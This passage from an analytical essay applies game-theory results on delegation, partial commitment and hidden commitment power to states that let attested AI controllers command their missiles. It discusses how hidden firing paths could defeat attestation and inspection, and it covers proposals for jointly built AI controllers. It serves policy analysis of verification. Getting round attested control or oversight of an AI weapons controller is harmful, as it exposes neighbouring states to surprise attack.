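A state that lets an AI decide when to fire is delegating, as a company does when it hires a negotiator. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give a bargaining example. One player can offer to split $6 by keeping $5 and giving the other player $1, or the reverse. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. If the second player is bargaining in person, it would accept $1, so the first player offers $1.

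The second player can do better by hiring an agent whose contract pays only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. The first player makes the high offer if it can see the contract, but if the contract is secret, the first player may suspect that the agent is allowed to accept $1.

Koçkesen and Ok cite a 1991 result by Katz that delegation under unobservable contracts does not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes. They show that delegation can still help if the other side knows it is facing an agent, since few people would pay for an agent who changed nothing. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes cases in which delegation helps even though nobody else observes it. Whether it helps depends on the type of delegation, the possibility of repetition and the chance that others observe it.

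Attestation should make the controller's "contract" much easier to see than an ordinary employment contract, because the neighbor has the code. But Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the player and the agent do not renegotiate after the game begins. Without that assumption, the second player could respond to a $1 offer by calling the agent to change the contract. A hidden firing path gives a state's leaders the same opportunity, because they can overrule the controller after the neighbor has relied on it and stood down.

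Some marketing researchers argued that manufacturers use independent middlemen to commit themselves to more profitable competitive behavior. *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists* finds that this effect disappears unless the companies can credibly guarantee that they have no unobservable agreements, and calls such guarantees "virtually impossible to maintain credibly". Of these results, this one transfers most directly to states, because a side agreement makes the visible contract irrelevant just as a hidden path makes the attested code irrelevant. However, states could in principle offer better guarantees than companies, which don't usually let competitors inspect their offices.

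### Nearly full commitment power

*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) shows that a state that has committed almost all its possible actions can still get far less than the full benefit of commitment. In the paper's model, an observer learns over time how often the committing player takes each action, but can't tell some actions apart.

One of the games can be pictured as a guard who watches one of 100 gates each night. A thief studies the guard's habits, then either raids a gate or stays at home. Raiding an unguarded gate is worth 0.505 to the thief, raiding the guarded one is worth nothing, and staying at home is worth 0.5. If the guard chooses every gate equally often, a raid is worth 0.99 × 0.505 on average, or just under 0.5, so the thief stays at home.

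Suppose the thief can't tell whether the guard is at gate 1 or gate 2, and the guard finds gate 2 slightly more comfortable. The guard has no reason to go to gate 1, because nobody would notice the difference. The thief knows this and raids gate 1. The thief can still see perfectly whether the guard is at any of the other 98 gates, but the value of the guard's commitment has fallen from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

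Conitzer also solved thousands of randomly generated games and found that the typical case was much better. Commitment kept most of its value even when the observer could only sort the leader's actions into two groups. But a military commitment is unlike a random game, because the state will look for the gap that helps it most. If one hidden path can command the whole force, the loss is probably closer to the one in the thief's story. If the path can command only 20 missiles out of 1,000, the loss may be closer to the typical case.

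Partial commitment can be worse than none. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024) give an example of two companies in which the leader can commit only to a range of output levels. The leader would earn 0.40 with full commitment and about 0.12 with none. With one set of possible ranges, it earns only about 0.08 in one equilibrium. The range that includes its normal output also includes a very low output, and the competitor would respond to that range as if the leader had chosen the low output, so the leader settles for a poor alternative.

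A state could have a similar problem if it disclosed the controller for half its forces and the neighbor assumed the worst about the other half. But Bizzotto and colleagues also show that if the ranges are unbroken and don't overlap, the leader never does worse than its worst result without commitment. The danger comes from categories that group very different actions together. A state would create such a category if it declared only that "other control paths exist", which could mean a maintenance socket or a complete second command system.

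### When only the worst case counts

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* cites two of the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of why rational states go to war. They may be unable to commit to peace, and they have reasons to misrepresent private information such as their military strength. A hidden firing path involves both problems, because whether it exists is private information about the state's strength and also determines whether the state's commitment is real.

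*Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies people whose ability to keep a promise is secret. The main example is a borrower who promises to repay an investor with interest. If the borrower refuses to pay, a court seizes the borrower's assets. A borrower with more valuable assets can credibly promise more interest and so attract a larger investment, but only the borrower knows what the assets are worth.

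In Li's formulas, a borrower known to have assets of 0.75 can offer 50 percent interest and earn 0.25. One known to have only 0.24 can offer 20 percent and earn 0.16. If the investor can't tell them apart, both earn 0.16, however unlikely the poorer borrower is. The proof uses a standard rule for what people should conclude from an unexpected offer. For policy, this means disclosure helps only if it rules out the worst case.

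Applied to states, this would mean that an honest state gains nothing by showing that it probably has no hidden path. Reducing the chance of a hidden controller for the whole force from 10 percent to 2 percent would not help it, but proving that no hidden path could command more than 20 missiles would. In the example of the neighbor deciding whether to take its bombers off alert, however, a fall from 20 percent to 10 percent was enough to change the decision. The models differ partly because Li's borrower can finely adjust the terms, whereas the neighbor only chooses whether to stand down.

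Li's borrower and investor also deal with each other only once. Li notes that earlier research on repeated relationships found that private information of this kind does affect the outcome. Two states that inspect each other every year for decades have a repeated relationship, but a single surprise attack could end it. Li's conclusion is therefore a reasonable warning about hidden paths that could win a war, but probably too pessimistic about smaller ones.

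### Building a new system together

A more radical proposal would let the neighbor help build the controller. Tim Freeman suggested that one AI could prove its source code to another by having both supervise the construction of its replacement. Once the new machine was running the agreed code, the old AI would transfer all its resources to it and shut down.

Wei Dai extended the idea to mergers. Two AIs would agree on a program, build one machine to run it, transfer everything they owned to that machine and then both shut down. Dai wanted a way to enforce agreements without a court, and openly assumed that the necessary technology would exist. For two states, the procedure might be:

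1. The states agree on the code that will command their forces.
2. Engineers from both countries build the machine from parts that each side has examined.
3. Each state transfers all its forces to the machine.
4. Each state shuts down its old command systems.

Joint construction has an advantage over attestation. The neighbor's own engineers watched the machine being assembled, so the neighbor doesn't have to trust an American chip company or a report signed inside the other state's building.

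Neither state would want to transfer its forces first. Dai's solution was to program the machine to carry out the joint plan only if both states transfer. If only one does, the machine acts entirely for that state. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the program would cooperate if every player had transferred and defect otherwise, so a player would lose nothing by transferring first.

This works in the model because transferring is a single yes-or-no move that the machine can observe, but an army has no such move. A state with 1,000 missiles could transfer 980 and declare that it had no others, and the machine would count 980 out of 980. Checking the "all" in Freeman's proposal requires a complete list of the state's weapons and control paths, which inspectors also can't establish for a state with an attested controller.

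A state can transfer control of its missiles to an AI more easily than control of its people. When Dai presented the idea, one critic objected that each side would also have to trust everyone who owed allegiance to the other. Starting up a military AI does not end officers' loyalty to their government, and a government that has officially shut down its command system can still telephone them.

Another suggestion was to transfer resources gradually, perhaps a tenth at a time. That would limit what either state could lose if the other stopped halfway. It would not reveal hidden forces, because the transfers would include only the resources each state had declared.

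A merged system would at least make hidden weapons less useful. If two states each transferred 980 missiles and one secretly kept 20 more, the joint machine would command 1,960 and could retaliate against a state that used its hidden ones. Each government would therefore need to be confident only that the other had kept too few weapons to destroy the machine or its missiles. But few governments would accept a machine that could fire their own missiles at them, and the hold-fire commitment requires much less of a state.

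### Responding when the other side stops verifying

Although a state could stop verifying its weapons at any moment, Aarne and Petrie argue that verification could be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind when the other breaks its commitment.

They support a broader version of this argument with a simple model of two blocs that have agreed to limit AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. A bloc that defects first restarts the race, which it wins with probability w. Winning is worth V, while losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race brings catastrophe with probability d, the agreement is stable when

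V(1 − d)w < 1.

Aarne and Petrie think reasonable values are up to 1.5 for V and at least 10 percent for d. If V is 1.5 and d is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below about 74 percent. They expect quick detection to keep that chance closer to 50 percent, because the other bloc can also abandon the limits before it falls far behind.

The argument is persuasive for AI development, which takes months. Aarne and Petrie note that it would fail if a defector could gain a decisive advantage within hours, which they don't find particularly plausible for AI at present. A missile attack, however, can be over in less than an hour. If a surprise attack on a neighbor that has stood down has a 90 percent chance of success, the left side of the formula is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.2, and the agreement is unstable.

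If the neighbor keeps submarines at sea that could survive the attack and strike back, the chance of catastrophe might be 50 percent. The left side then falls to about 0.7, and the agreement is stable again. This stability comes from the submarines, which would deter the state even if nobody had verified anything.

A hidden firing path also avoids triggering a response. Aarne and Petrie describe a side that visibly stops verifying or gets caught, but a state with a second controller can keep sending flawless attestation reports until it launches its missiles.

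When inspectors find a hidden path in time, the neighbor still has to decide how strongly to respond. Aarne and Petrie point out that finding one secret data center would raise doubts about others, although the offender could try to rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while. The same would be true of a hidden receiver. The neighbor can't forgive every discovery, because the state would then have little reason to stop cheating, but the agreement won't last long if the neighbor abandons it over every old radio.

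Reciprocating is therefore most useful if the neighbor takes only steps that it can quickly reverse and that leave it able to strike back. If it took half its bombers off alert but kept its submarines at sea, it might gain 2 instead of 3, but would lose only 3 instead of 20 if attacked. It could then accept up to a 20 percent chance of attack. If a state with a hidden path would still attack half the time, the neighbor would need to be only 60 percent sure of exclusive control, compared with 83 percent for standing down completely. A hidden path would also be less useful to the state, because a surprise attack would do less damage and would probably bring retaliation.
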